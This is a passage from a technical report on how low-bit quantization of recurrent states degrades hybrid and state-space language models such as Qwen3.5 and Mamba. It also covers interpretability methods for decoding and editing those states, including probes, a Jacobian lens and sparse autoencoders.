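A setting that scores above the last row is worse than having no recurrent memory. Recalculating the scale at every token scored above that row in all three models. Even the best result for Qwen3.5-0.8B, an increase of 2.05 nats, multiplies perplexity by 7.8.

Computing a new scale at every token lets the scale follow the state as it changes, but it can also make rounding errors grow, because the software computes each scale from a state that already contains them. If those errors enlarge the biggest entry in a group, the next scale is larger, which makes the grid coarser and the next errors larger too. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the norm of the state rose from about 17 to the thousands within 2,048 tokens with a new scale at every token, but stayed at 17 to 18 with a fixed scale.

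To check that this loop caused the explosion, Jiang ran a full-precision copy of the model on the same text and took the scales from its state. The software still rounded the other state at every token, but errors in that state could no longer affect the scale. The average norm fell from 35,000 to 21. (A few articles dominated the first figure, and the median was 268.)

Prediction improved much less than the norm, so an auditor who watched only the norm would have wrongly concluded that the model was repaired. Stopping the explosion at 4 bits reduced the extra loss only from 5.39 to 3.57 nats. With the scales still taken from the full-precision copy, the extra loss was 1.56 nats at 6 bits and 0.31 at 8 bits. Most of the damage at 4 bits therefore came from the coarse grid itself, though Jiang couldn't separate the immediate effect of rounding from the gradual loss of small updates.

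The harm from rounding kept growing in the Qwen models on longer texts, made by joining articles. The best 4-bit setting for Qwen3.5-0.8B beat the zeroed state by 1.23 nats after 2,048 tokens and 0.24 after 16,384, but had no advantage after 32,768. With 8 bits, the extra loss grew from 0.26 to 0.62 nats over the same range. Mamba-2 showed no significant growth beyond 2,048 tokens, but the test could have missed some because it used only seven texts and identical runs varied somewhat.

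### Why retrieval tests miss the damage

With a fixed 4-bit scale, Qwen3.5-0.8B still retrieved the planted fact in 88% of trials after 2,048 rounded steps. On ordinary text, the same setting raised the loss by 4.82 nats, more than erasing the state does, and so multiplied perplexity by about 124. One strongly stored fact can remain retrievable despite errors that ruin the many weaker associations needed for ordinary prediction. In a hybrid model, attention may also retrieve the fact from the KV cache.

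Many retrieval tests also round the state only a few times. Shin reports that Qwen3.5-4B with a 4-bit state scored 96% at a context of 4,000 tokens and 100% at 16,000. But the model read the context with an unrounded state. The software then rounded the state once, and once more for each of up to 32 generated tokens, so even the 16,000-token test rounded it at most 33 times.

Tasks with long answers gave a different result. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the same model wrote about 2,900 tokens per answer, and an 8-bit state lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 34.5%. The 8-bit state raised the loss over 256 tokens of ordinary text by only 0.004 nats. Natural text is therefore a better test than retrieval, but it also has to be long enough for rounding error to build up.

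### Why another team found 8 bits sufficient

Nazari, Tumma and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (November 2026). They stored the states of three hybrid models in 8 bits. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 51.2% to 48.4% for Nemotron-H 8B, and from 63.6% to 62.6% for Kimi Linear 48B.

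Bit width explains much of the apparent disagreement. Jiang's worst results are for 4 bits, and the accuracy of the models in the November paper also collapsed at 4 bits. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 95.9% to 8.0%, and Nemotron-H fell from 92.3% to 3.5%.

The choice of scales matters almost as much. Each row of the matrix $S$ produces one number of the layer's output, and each column belongs to one dimension of the key. A row with very large entries makes only its own output less precise if every row has its own scale, but it makes all the other rows less precise if every column has its own scale instead. With 8 bits and stochastic rounding, Qwen3.5-9B scored 96.4% on GSM8K with a scale per row and 47.8% with a scale per column.

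This also helps explain why the papers disagree about stochastic rounding. Nazari and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3.5-9B's AIME score at 8 bits from 54.0% to 79.5%. In Jiang's 4-bit test, it added 6.71 nats to the loss even when the scales came from the full-precision copy, and Shin found it was the worst option. Shin used one scale per column, and stochastic rounding also ruined Qwen3.5-9B with that arrangement in the November paper. At 4 bits, it harmed that model even with one scale per row. Jiang describes the scales only as per-channel, so it isn't clear which arrangement that test used.

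Shin proposes that when an update is small, rounding to the nearest value often returns the number already stored and so adds no new noise, while stochastic rounding keeps adding some. In Qwen3.5-0.8B with a 4-bit KV cache, 4-bit rounding of the state made predictions 1.1 nats worse, while random noise of the same size at every token made them 10.0 nats worse. Rounding to the nearest value can therefore lose small updates and still do less harm than a noisy method that preserves them on average.

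Model size probably also explains part of the difference. In Shin's tests, the loss from a 4-bit state was 1.05 nats for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 0.28 for the 9-billion model, although the 2-billion model did worst, at 1.81. Jiang's three models all have fewer than 3 billion parameters. The loss figures also aren't directly comparable, because Jiang averages over tokens, while Nazari and colleagues report the median, which doesn't reflect rare but severe errors.

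The type of layer is a weaker explanation. Shin found no measurable loss from a 4-bit state in Falcon-H1, a Mamba-2 hybrid, and suspects that the delta rule makes Qwen's state fragile. But the Falcon-H1 test covered only 256 tokens, and both Jiang's Mamba-2 and the Mamba-2 hybrid Nemotron-H failed badly at 4 bits over longer runs.

Shorter sequences can't explain the optimistic results, because Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 30,000 tokens per AIME answer, close to the length of Jiang's longest test. Within the November paper, length did seem to matter at lower precision. With an average of 5 bits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.1% on GSM8K, close to its full-precision score. On AIME, where its answers are about twelve times as long, its score fell from 83.3% to 25.0%. AIME is also harder, so length may not be the only reason.

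The strongest evidence that the method matters comes from one model at one bit width. In *LeapQuant*, Pan, Xi and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3.5-9B with an 8-bit state on AIME, though with problems from a different year:

| 8-bit method for Qwen3.5-9B | Source | AIME score | Score with a 32-bit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at every token | Pan and colleagues | 7.1% | 87.9% |
| Rounding to nearest at every token, one scale per row | Nazari and colleagues | 54.0% | 82.3% |
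| Stochastic rounding at every token, one scale per row | Nazari and colleagues | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Rounding once per 16 tokens | Pan and colleagues | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| Rounding once per 16 tokens, with protection for large values | Pan and colleagues | 87.9% | 87.9% |

Calling a state "8-bit" therefore doesn't fully describe what was tested. Sixteen bits can also be too few. When the software rounded at every token, storing this model's state in bfloat16, which gives up precision to cover a wide range of magnitudes, lowered the AIME score from 87.9% to 72.1%.

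### Four ways to limit the error

**Rounding once per window.** The method in *LeapQuant* leaves the stored state unchanged for 16 tokens and keeps their updates in a small, more precise buffer. The layer computes its outputs from both the state and the buffer, and the software combines the two and rounds the result only at the end of the window. In the one-number memory, this lowers the limit for errors of constant sign from 1,000 times a single error to about 63 times, and the typical size for independent errors from 22 times to under 6 times. Small updates such as 0.3 also no longer vanish, because sixteen of them add up to nearly 5 before the software rounds them.

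The full method also stores the strongest patterns in the matrix separately at 16 bits, so the numbers left to round are smaller. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B stayed within about 3 points of its 32-bit scores on all four tasks, even with a 4-bit state. Two other models lost over 12 points on some tasks at 4 bits.

**Recomputing the state from stored inputs.** *ReplaySSM*, by Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), also combines a saved state with a buffer of recent inputs, but it can keep the saved state at two levels of precision. On most steps, the layer computes its output from the low-precision copy. Every 16 tokens, the software updates the more precise version from the stored inputs and makes a new low-precision copy from it. Rounding errors in the low-precision copy affect the current output but never enter a later state, much like errors in a KV cache.

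After 128,000 tokens, the predictions of Qwen3.5-4B with a single 4-bit state had a KL divergence of 0.136 nats from those of the 32-bit model. The divergence was only 0.0038 nats with 4-bit copies for output and a 32-bit state for updates. Across four models, a single 4-bit state lowered scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by an average of 13 points. Using a 16-bit state for updates reduced the loss to 2.4 points. The software has to store both versions of the state, so the method mainly reduces memory traffic rather than the amount of memory used.

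**Error feedback.** This method saves what rounding removed and adds it back before the next rounding:

$$U_t = \hat S_t + r_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde S_t = Q(U_t), \qquad r_t = U_t - \tilde S_t$$

Here $\hat S_t$ is the newly updated state, and $U_t$ is that state plus the remainder from the previous token. $Q$ rounds this sum, $\tilde S_t$ is the stored result and $r_t$ is the new remainder. Small writes add up in the remainder until they are large enough to change the stored state. For example, suppose the state starts at 0, is stored in steps of 1, and each token adds 0.3. The first write rounds to 0 and leaves a remainder of 0.3. The second raises the sum to 0.6, which rounds to 1 and leaves a remainder of −0.4.

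In Shin's GSM8K test, error feedback raised accuracy with an 8-bit state from 34.5% to 60.0%, matching the baseline, and with a 6-bit state from 10.5% to 56.0%. The extra loss with 6 or 8 bits barely grew between 256 and 1,024 generated tokens, which suggests that the method stops rounding error from building up. But storing the remainder takes another 16 bits per number, so an 8-bit state with error feedback needs 24 bits per number while a request is running, more than the 16-bit state it replaces. It saves space only in copies kept for later reuse.

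**More bits for slowly fading channels.** A rounding error does more harm the longer it lasts. *DAMP* estimates the risk of each key channel by multiplying its squared rounding error by how much of that error survives over the next 256 updates. It then stores the riskiest 16 of 128 channels in each head at 16 bits and the others at 8, for an average of 9.9 bits including the scales. On AIME, Qwen3.6-35B scored 18.5% with plain 8-bit storage. Rescaling and reordering the value dimensions raised this to 64.0%, and adding the extra bits raised it to 83.8%, compared with 85.5% at 32 bits. Kimi K3 went from 89.2% with plain 8-bit storage to 97.5%, slightly above its 32-bit score.

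The Qwen result provides little evidence about fading, because all channels in a Gated DeltaNet head share one keep factor and *DAMP* protects the same number of channels in every head. Which channels it protects therefore depends almost entirely on rounding error. In Kimi Linear, where channels fade at different rates, choosing channels by the combined criterion gave 62.9% on AIME, compared with 61.4% for rounding error alone and 59.1% for a random choice.

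Nazari and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave 6 bits to the slowest-fading half of Qwen3.5-9B's heads and 4 bits to the rest. The median extra loss was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.267 when they chose the 6-bit heads at random. But the slowest-fading layers are not always the most sensitive. Shin found that the first recurrent layer was by far the most sensitive, although its state fades unusually fast. In Jiang's tests, an elaborate search for the layers to protect did no better than protecting the first three.

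### A test protocol

1. **Run a full-precision reference.** The tester keeps the state in 32-bit form in one run and feeds exactly the same text to the quantized version. A 16-bit reference may already be damaged. Repeating the reference run shows how much results vary without any change. Jiang's Gated DeltaNet runs were identical, while the loss of Mamba-2 on a single document varied by a few hundredths of a nat.

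2. **Add a zero-state control.** A third run clears the recurrent state at every token and, in a hybrid, leaves the KV cache intact. If this run predicts as well as the reference, the text doesn't test the recurrent memory. If it predicts as well as the quantized version, the stored state has no remaining value for that text.

3. **Use natural text as well as retrieval.** The tester should report the mean loss and the worst documents, since a median can hide rare failures. In the retrieval test, many rounded steps have to separate the fact from the question.

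4. **Count rounded steps, not the length of the context.** Useful checkpoints are 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 steps, and the last one should be at least as long as the longest output the deployed model may write. Jiang's results show why a short test isn't enough. At 512 steps, a new scale at every token beat a fixed one in two of the three models, but by 2,048 it was worse in all three. To compare shorter horizons fairly, Jiang kept the context at 2,048 tokens and rounded only the last part of it, so that every run predicted the same continuation.

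5. **Let the model write long answers.** Besides accuracy, the tester should record how many answers reach the length limit. With 8-bit rounding to the nearest value, 792 of Qwen3.5-9B's 1,920 AIME answers ran to the limit of 65,536 tokens, compared with 240 at full precision.

6. **State the horizon with the result.** A usable report might read "8 bits, one scale per value dimension, stochastic rounding at every token, tested to 32,768 generated tokens". If the deployed model later writes 100,000 tokens, the tester has to run the test again at that length.

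## Decoding what the state contains

The tests so far can show that a state has lost or distorted something, but not what it holds. An auditor may need to know whether the state still contains a customer's address, or which of two instructions it has kept. The raw numbers don't help much, because very different numbers can encode the same memory.

### Why a single value has no fixed meaning

Suppose a layer's state is two numbers that start at zero. At each token, the layer multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, adds the input to both, and outputs their sum. A second layer stores the sum and difference of those two numbers instead. Its new sum is 0.7 times the old sum plus 0.2 times the old difference plus twice the input, and its new difference is 0.2 times the old sum plus 0.7 times the old difference. It outputs the new sum.

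| Input | State of the first layer | State of the second layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 3.6, 2 | 5.6, 1.6 | 5.6 |

The outputs agree for every possible input, yet after the first token the second entry is 4 in one layer and 0 in the other. In general, any invertible matrix $T$ gives an equivalent layer if the update, write and read change with it:

$$h' = Th, \qquad A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad B' = TB, \qquad C' = CT^{-1}$$

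The output is the same because $C'h' = CT^{-1}Th = Ch$.

A layer's update rule determines which $T$ it allows. Mamba-2 multiplies a head's whole state by one decay gate, so any $T$ works. Gated DeltaNet's keys must keep length 1, which still allows any rotation. The original Mamba decays entries at different rates, so mixing them would break its entry-by-entry update, but each entry can always be rescaled. For example, doubling an entry and its write while halving its read leaves the layer's output unchanged.

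Mamba-3 rotates its state as it processes tokens, so within a single run a researcher can record the state in fixed coordinates or in coordinates that rotate with the current token. Wang and Reid had to convert the states and their derivatives to the same coordinates before averaging over tokens.

Even in one fixed set of coordinates, the largest values may have little to do with the text. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured the energy of each state, the sum of its squared entries, in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the median Gated DeltaNet head, 75% of the energy lay along one fixed direction, the head's average value vector. Replacing this part with its average over other prompts raised the loss by only 0.002 nats. Most of the head's information about the prompt was in the remainder, and a median of six directions held 90% of the remainder's energy.

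A heat map of such a state mostly shows a pattern that doesn't depend on what the model has read. Before comparing states, a tester should therefore remove the component along the head's average value vector, but only from the copy being analysed. Removing it from the running model raised the loss by 0.073 nats, because the layer normalises its output and this component affects the scale.

### Probes on the state

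A probe avoids the coordinate problem by learning from labeled examples where in the state a property appears. The tester saves the state at a chosen point in many texts, labels each text for the property, and trains a linear classifier on the flattened state, as Yarden and colleagues did separately for each layer. The resulting probe applies only to the model and layer it was trained on.

Probe results are easy to misread because the state is so large. In a recurrent layer with 48 heads and a 128 × 128 matrix in each, the state has 786,432 numbers. With a thousand training texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on unseen texts is evidence that the state encodes the property. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels gives a chance baseline for that accuracy. The texts also need to vary the property independently of whatever usually occurs with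 it. If Alice is in the garden in every text that mentions her, a probe for "garden" may just detect Alice.

Training a separate probe for every layer and token position shows where a piece of information becomes readable. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* calls this a sequence-layer map and applies it to the residual stream. Mapping the recurrent state in the same way would require training the probes on saved states.

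### The recurrence as an attention map

The next method needs no training. Because the update is linear, repeated substitution turns a layer's output into a weighted sum of all inputs so far. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Token Merging*, give the weight of token $s$ at token $t$ as

$$\alpha_{t,s} = C_t\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\bar A_r\Big)\bar B_s$$

This is the write at $s$, multiplied by the gates since then and by the read at $t$. The weights form an implicit attention map, like the weights of an attention layer. The map doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since every $T$ cancels against a $T^{-1}$.

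Take three tokens with inputs 4, 2 and 1, a state of two numbers, and one gate for the whole state:

| Token | Gate | Write vector | Read vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.9 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |

The weight of token 1 at token 3 is the product of the two gates, 0.45, times the inner product of (2, −1) and (1, 0), which is 2. That gives 0.9. The other entries follow in the same way:

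| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At token 1 | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| At token 2 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 5.6 |
| At token 3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.6 |

Running the recurrence gives the same outputs. The state goes from (4, 0) to (3.6, 2) to (2.8, 1), and the last read returns 2 × 2.8 − 1 = 4.6.

Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and need not sum to one. They also leave out the size of the inputs. At token 3, the largest weight belongs to token 3, but token 1 contributes most, because 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 is more than 2 × 1. Wen and colleagues found this problem in Mamba models that read images. Whatever the image showed, the map was highest around the class token, which collects information for classifying the image. Multiplying each weight by its input shows more accurately what the layer passes on.

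In a delta-rule layer, each gate becomes the matrix $\alpha_r(I - \beta_r k_r k_r^\top)$, so a later write can reduce an earlier token's weight even if the keep factor $\alpha_r$ stays at 1.

The map stops at the recurrence's output, so it doesn't show how much each token affects the answer. If a later layer subtracts the 3.6 that came from token 1, that token has no effect on the answer, though its weight is still 0.9. A token with a weight of zero can also affect the answer through another layer. Multiplying the maps of successive layers doesn't solve this, because the output gates, normalisation and feed-forward parts between them are nonlinear. In a high layer, the input at position $s$ also includes information from earlier words, which lower layers have mixed in.

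### A lens from the state to words

A lens applies a model's later layers, or an approximation of them, to produce words. The simplest one, the logit lens, applies the model's output head to the residual stream of an earlier layer, which assumes that all layers represent words in the same way. The logit lens can't take a recurrent state because the state has the wrong dimensions. Koren and colleagues avoided this mismatch in a simplified layer by multiplying the state by the model's query and output weights, but a deep model has many layers between a state and the output words.

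Wang and Reid instead adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the model's final residual vectors when one number in the state changes slightly. For a state $s_t$ and final residual vectors $z_u$, the lens is the average

$$J^{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_t}\sum_{u\ge t} z_u\right]$$

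To read a state, the tester multiplies it by $J$ and applies the model's final normalisation and output head, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A fixed change of the state's coordinates doesn't affect these scores, because it changes the derivatives in $J$ in the opposite way.

This full-path form includes a state's effects on the layer's current output and, through later states, on its later outputs. The readout-only form includes only the effects that pass through the current output. Suppose a one-number memory has a keep factor of 0.9, three tokens remain including the current one, and each unit of output adds one unit to the final vector at the same token. The readout-only derivative is 1, and the full-path derivative is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The full-path form can detect content that the layer will only read later.

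Wang and Reid averaged the derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of up to 128 tokens, leaving out the first 16 positions and the last one. They used no concept labels, so the lens can't have learned the test answers. The lens is an average, but the true derivatives vary with context. In Mamba-2's residual stream, derivatives from different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 at the first block and 0.54 at block 56, where 1 means identical directions.

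### Recovering concepts that the prompt does not name

The test used six families of prompts: multihop questions, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association, and typo correction. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept. For example, Seattle is an intermediate step in completing "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" with "Canada".

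The score depends on how high the concept ranks among all words in the best block. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.5 and rank 100 or worse scores 0. It measures recovery by the lens, not whether the model answered correctly. For Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the full-path lens gave these results:

| Task family | Residual lens | State lens | State lens, scrambled state | Both lenses together |
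|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat the residual lens on all six. The scrambled control shuffles the state's entries before applying the lens, so it measures how often a concept ranks highly by chance when there are 63 blocks to choose from. For order of operations, the real state scored 0.795 and the scrambled one 0.164. For poetry, the real state scored only 0.052 above the scrambled one, so there is little evidence that the lens can read concepts in poems.

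The residual Jacobian lens was also a weak baseline on some tasks. On order of operations, the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, reached 0.666 from the residual stream. The state lens still scored higher than every residual method on every family, but by smaller margins than the first two columns suggest.

The advantage was less uniform in other models. When Wang and Reid used the better of the two state lenses for each family, it beat the residual lens on five of six families in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another. Adding the state and residual readouts together beat the residual lens on all six families in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and on five in each version of Mamba-3. These models have only 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

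A concept can stay readable in the state while it disappears from the residual stream. In the Space Needle prompt, Seattle ranked first in the state at block 28 from the word "Needle" to the end. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 in every block while the model read "its northern border", then came back at the last token. A question about the emerald birthstone gave the opposite result. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never reached the top 100 in the state, and the model correctly answered with month number 5.

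To measure memory over a longer stretch, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five in any block. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for the hybrid Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. For the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer, it was 2.1. The models never had to recite the list, so these counts don't measure how many words they could have recalled.

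### Editing the state through the lens

The lens also assigns each word a direction in the state. Moving the state along that direction should make the word more likely, so doing this can test whether the decoded content affects the output.

Suppose the source word's direction is $a = (1, 0)$, the target word's is $b = (0, 1)$, and the state is $(-3, 1)$. Exchanging the two coordinates gives $(1, -3)$. The target's coordinate has fallen from 1 to −3, so the edit pushes away from the word it should promote. Wang and Reid's sign-guarded edit avoids this by using the size of the source coordinate without its sign:

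$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

In the example, this gives $(-6, 4)$, and the target's coordinate rises.

They tested the edits on prompts such as "Name a country", where a model would normally answer Canada, and counted how often a chosen alternative such as Brazil entered the top five. A harder test replaced the intermediate concept in a two-hop question and looked for the answer that should follow from the new concept. The table covers edits to the recurrent state alone:

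| Model | Word named: exchange | Word named: sign-guarded | Word named: random direction, best run | Two-hop answer: sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 0 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 0 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 10 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 17 | 5 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size as the sign-guarded ones had almost no effect, so an edit's direction matters. The comparison with exchange is harder to interpret because the two methods make changes of different sizes. When Wang and Reid held Mamba-2's guarded edits to a small fixed size, successes fell from 258 to 49, although the target word still moved up in 332 of 335 trials.

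Making a model output a new concept by editing its internals is much easier than making it reason with that concept. If Newton replaces Einstein in a question about a first name, the answer should be Isaac, but editing the state and the residual stream together made all four models output Newton. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested two-hop answer in 16 trials, and editing both gave it in none. The models had answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly, so some failures may come from weak reasoning rather than from the edit.

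### Where hybrids hold recalled facts

A probe or lens on a hybrid model's recurrent state covers only part of the model's memory. When Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and they concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. Attention also mattered for retrieval in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), where a hybrid that kept only 10 of a transformer's 512 attention heads scored 99% on a key-value lookup task, while a version with no attention heads scored 13.2%.

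This shows that attention is necessary, but the recurrent layers may be too. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in every model they tested this way.

They then ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Before the last token, they copied the states of three recurrent layers from one run to the other. These layers sit just below the attention layer that does the lookup. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the run that supplied the states. Copying the states of two other recurrent blocks never had this effect. Further tests showed that the three layers mainly shape the attention layer's query, while the attention layer looks up the value. In this task, then,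 a probe on the three layers' states should look for the key ("mango") rather than the value ("wood").

Larger models spread this computation across several blocks. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the output of any single block did not redirect the answer, but replacing the outputs of five blocks together redirected it in 98% of cases.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division of labour between recurrent and attention layers when the model has to work out the key itself. In its stories, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and the model must say where the ball is. In the four hybrids examined in detail, recurrent layers carried "Alice" to an attention layer, which turned it into "garden".

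They also found some facts in the recurrent memory itself. In seven hybrids, they replaced the states of the layers after the last attention layer with states from a story where Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of them, this raised the odds of Alice's new location relative to her old one by a factor of up to 2.7, though the old location usually remained more likely. One of these four was a pruned and distilled version of a model where the swap didn't work, so an auditor can't infer from a model's family where it stores facts.

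*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* compares 340-million-parameter hybrids that differ in where their attention layers sit. Placement determined whether a model could recall, but barely changed scores on standard language tests. In full-attention models and some of the hybrids, the recalled item stopped being readable in the residual stream partway through the text and reappeared at the position of the answer. A gap in a sequence-layer map can therefore mean that the item is still stored in the KV cache.

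### Comparing features in Mamba and transformers

If Mamba represents text the way transformers do, auditors could reuse much of the existing work on transformers. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned features. Using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens to each Mamba feature. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features were aligned with one in Pythia.

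This figure is based on Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Two features count as "aligned" if their similarity is above 0.35, and the highest value for any pair was 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means they share only about 520 of them.

Chance could produce much of that. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens have an expected similarity of about 0.33. Sparse features should be active far less often, but Nagaraj and colleagues did not measure a baseline with random pairs. They also set the threshold after seeing the range of scores. The Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768, so each Mamba feature had many candidates for its best match. The smaller dictionary might also explain why one Mamba feature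 combined web addresses, hyphens and foreign capitals while its Pythia counterpart was specific to timestamps.

The main limitation for this report is that all the features come from the residual stream, so even perfect agreement there would reveal little about how Mamba organises its recurrent state. There is also evidence that models with different architectures can perform similarly while working differently inside (Wang, Tse and Zhu, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*), and *Retrievit* reports that state-space models, unlike transformers, place neighbouring positions close together in their embeddings.

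Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence of similarity, though only for one function. They replaced the recurrent block that forms the query in a small Granite hybrid, which uses Mamba-2, with the corresponding Gated DeltaNet block from a Qwen model. They used linear maps to translate between the two models' coordinates and left both models' weights unchanged. Accuracy on the dictionary task was 92% with the Qwen block, 1% when the original block was removed and not replaced, and at most 28% with controls that lacked the Qwen block's recurrent computation.

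### When decoding succeeds and when it fails

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that probing finds correlations, not causes, so a successful decoder doesn't prove that the model uses the decoded information. In all twelve models Kale and colleagues tested, a linear probe could still read "Alice" from the residual stream after an attention layer had looked up Alice's location, "garden". But in three hybrids with no later attention layers, transplanting the residual vector no longer made the model look up Alice's location.

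Wang and Reid removed what they had decoded from Mamba-2's states, deleting up to ten lens directions at a time throughout the middle half of the model. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct, so these answers didn't depend on the deleted content, even though it was readable.

If deleting content from the state doesn't change the answer, that doesn't prove the content was unused in the normal run, because the model may have had another copy. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues deleted the outputs of the three recurrent layers whose states had redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss. Replacing content with a plausible alternative is a better test of use than deleting it, even for a single write.

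A failed decoder is even harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form the decoder can't read. Suppose a state of two numbers records whether two people agree, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for agreement and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for disagreement. No linear probe can classify more than three of these four states correctly, but the product of the two numbers is always 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. In the hybrid models studied in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the accuracy of simple probes typically peaked in the middle layers and then fell, possibly because later layers combine the signals into forms that are harder to separate.

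The tester may also have read too few of the model's blocks. When Wang and Reid applied the lens to only some of Mamba-1's blocks, they recovered an average of 0.3 words per list. Using all 63 blocks raised the average to 7.5, though reading more blocks also produces more chance matches. On Mamba-2, decomposing the same lens output differently raised the count from 6.7 words to 18.6.

A tester can make a negative result more informative by planting known items in similar texts and counting how many the decoder finds. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a state holds a certain address, and the decoder never reports an address that isn't there. If the decoder finds 95% of planted addresses but doesn't find this one, the probability that the state holds it falls to about 5%. If the decoder finds only 40% of planted addresses, the same negative result lowers the probability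 only to about 38%.

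## Testing what a single memory write does

Probes and lenses read a state that thousands of tokens have written to. A finer test replaces one write and measures how the model's predictions change. The replacement comes from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Nagaraj and colleagues used to compare Mamba with a transformer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, such as the residual vector at one token, from a few parts (features) of a learned dictionary. For an activation $h$, it computes

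$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the parts, $z$ holds a coefficient for each part, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. In the common TopK version, $\sigma$ sets all but the $k$ largest coefficients to zero. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat h$ and $h$.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two parts can rebuild it together, but the third can do so alone with a coefficient of 5. If $k = 1$, the autoencoder has to use the third. This limit favours parts that match recurring patterns in the data, which people can often recognise.

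*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides such dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-9B, each dictionary has about 65,000 parts, with 50 or 100 active at a time. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an answer to an English prompt, the team found a strongly active part for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. But all these dictionaries describe the residual stream, not the recurrent state that most layers of the Qwen3.5 models keep.

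### Why the parts have to be matrices

In a Gated DeltaNet head, each token writes the product of a value vector and a key vector, $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$. With the value (1, 2), the key (3, 1) and $\beta = 1$, the write is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\6 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

A single write is a 128 × 128 matrix in which every row is a multiple of the key. A part from a residual-stream dictionary is a single vector, so it can't replace the write. A tester could flatten the 128 × 128 state into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it, but each part could then be any 128 × 128 matrix, which may take up to 128 separate writes to produce. Replacing a single write with such a part would test many writes at once.

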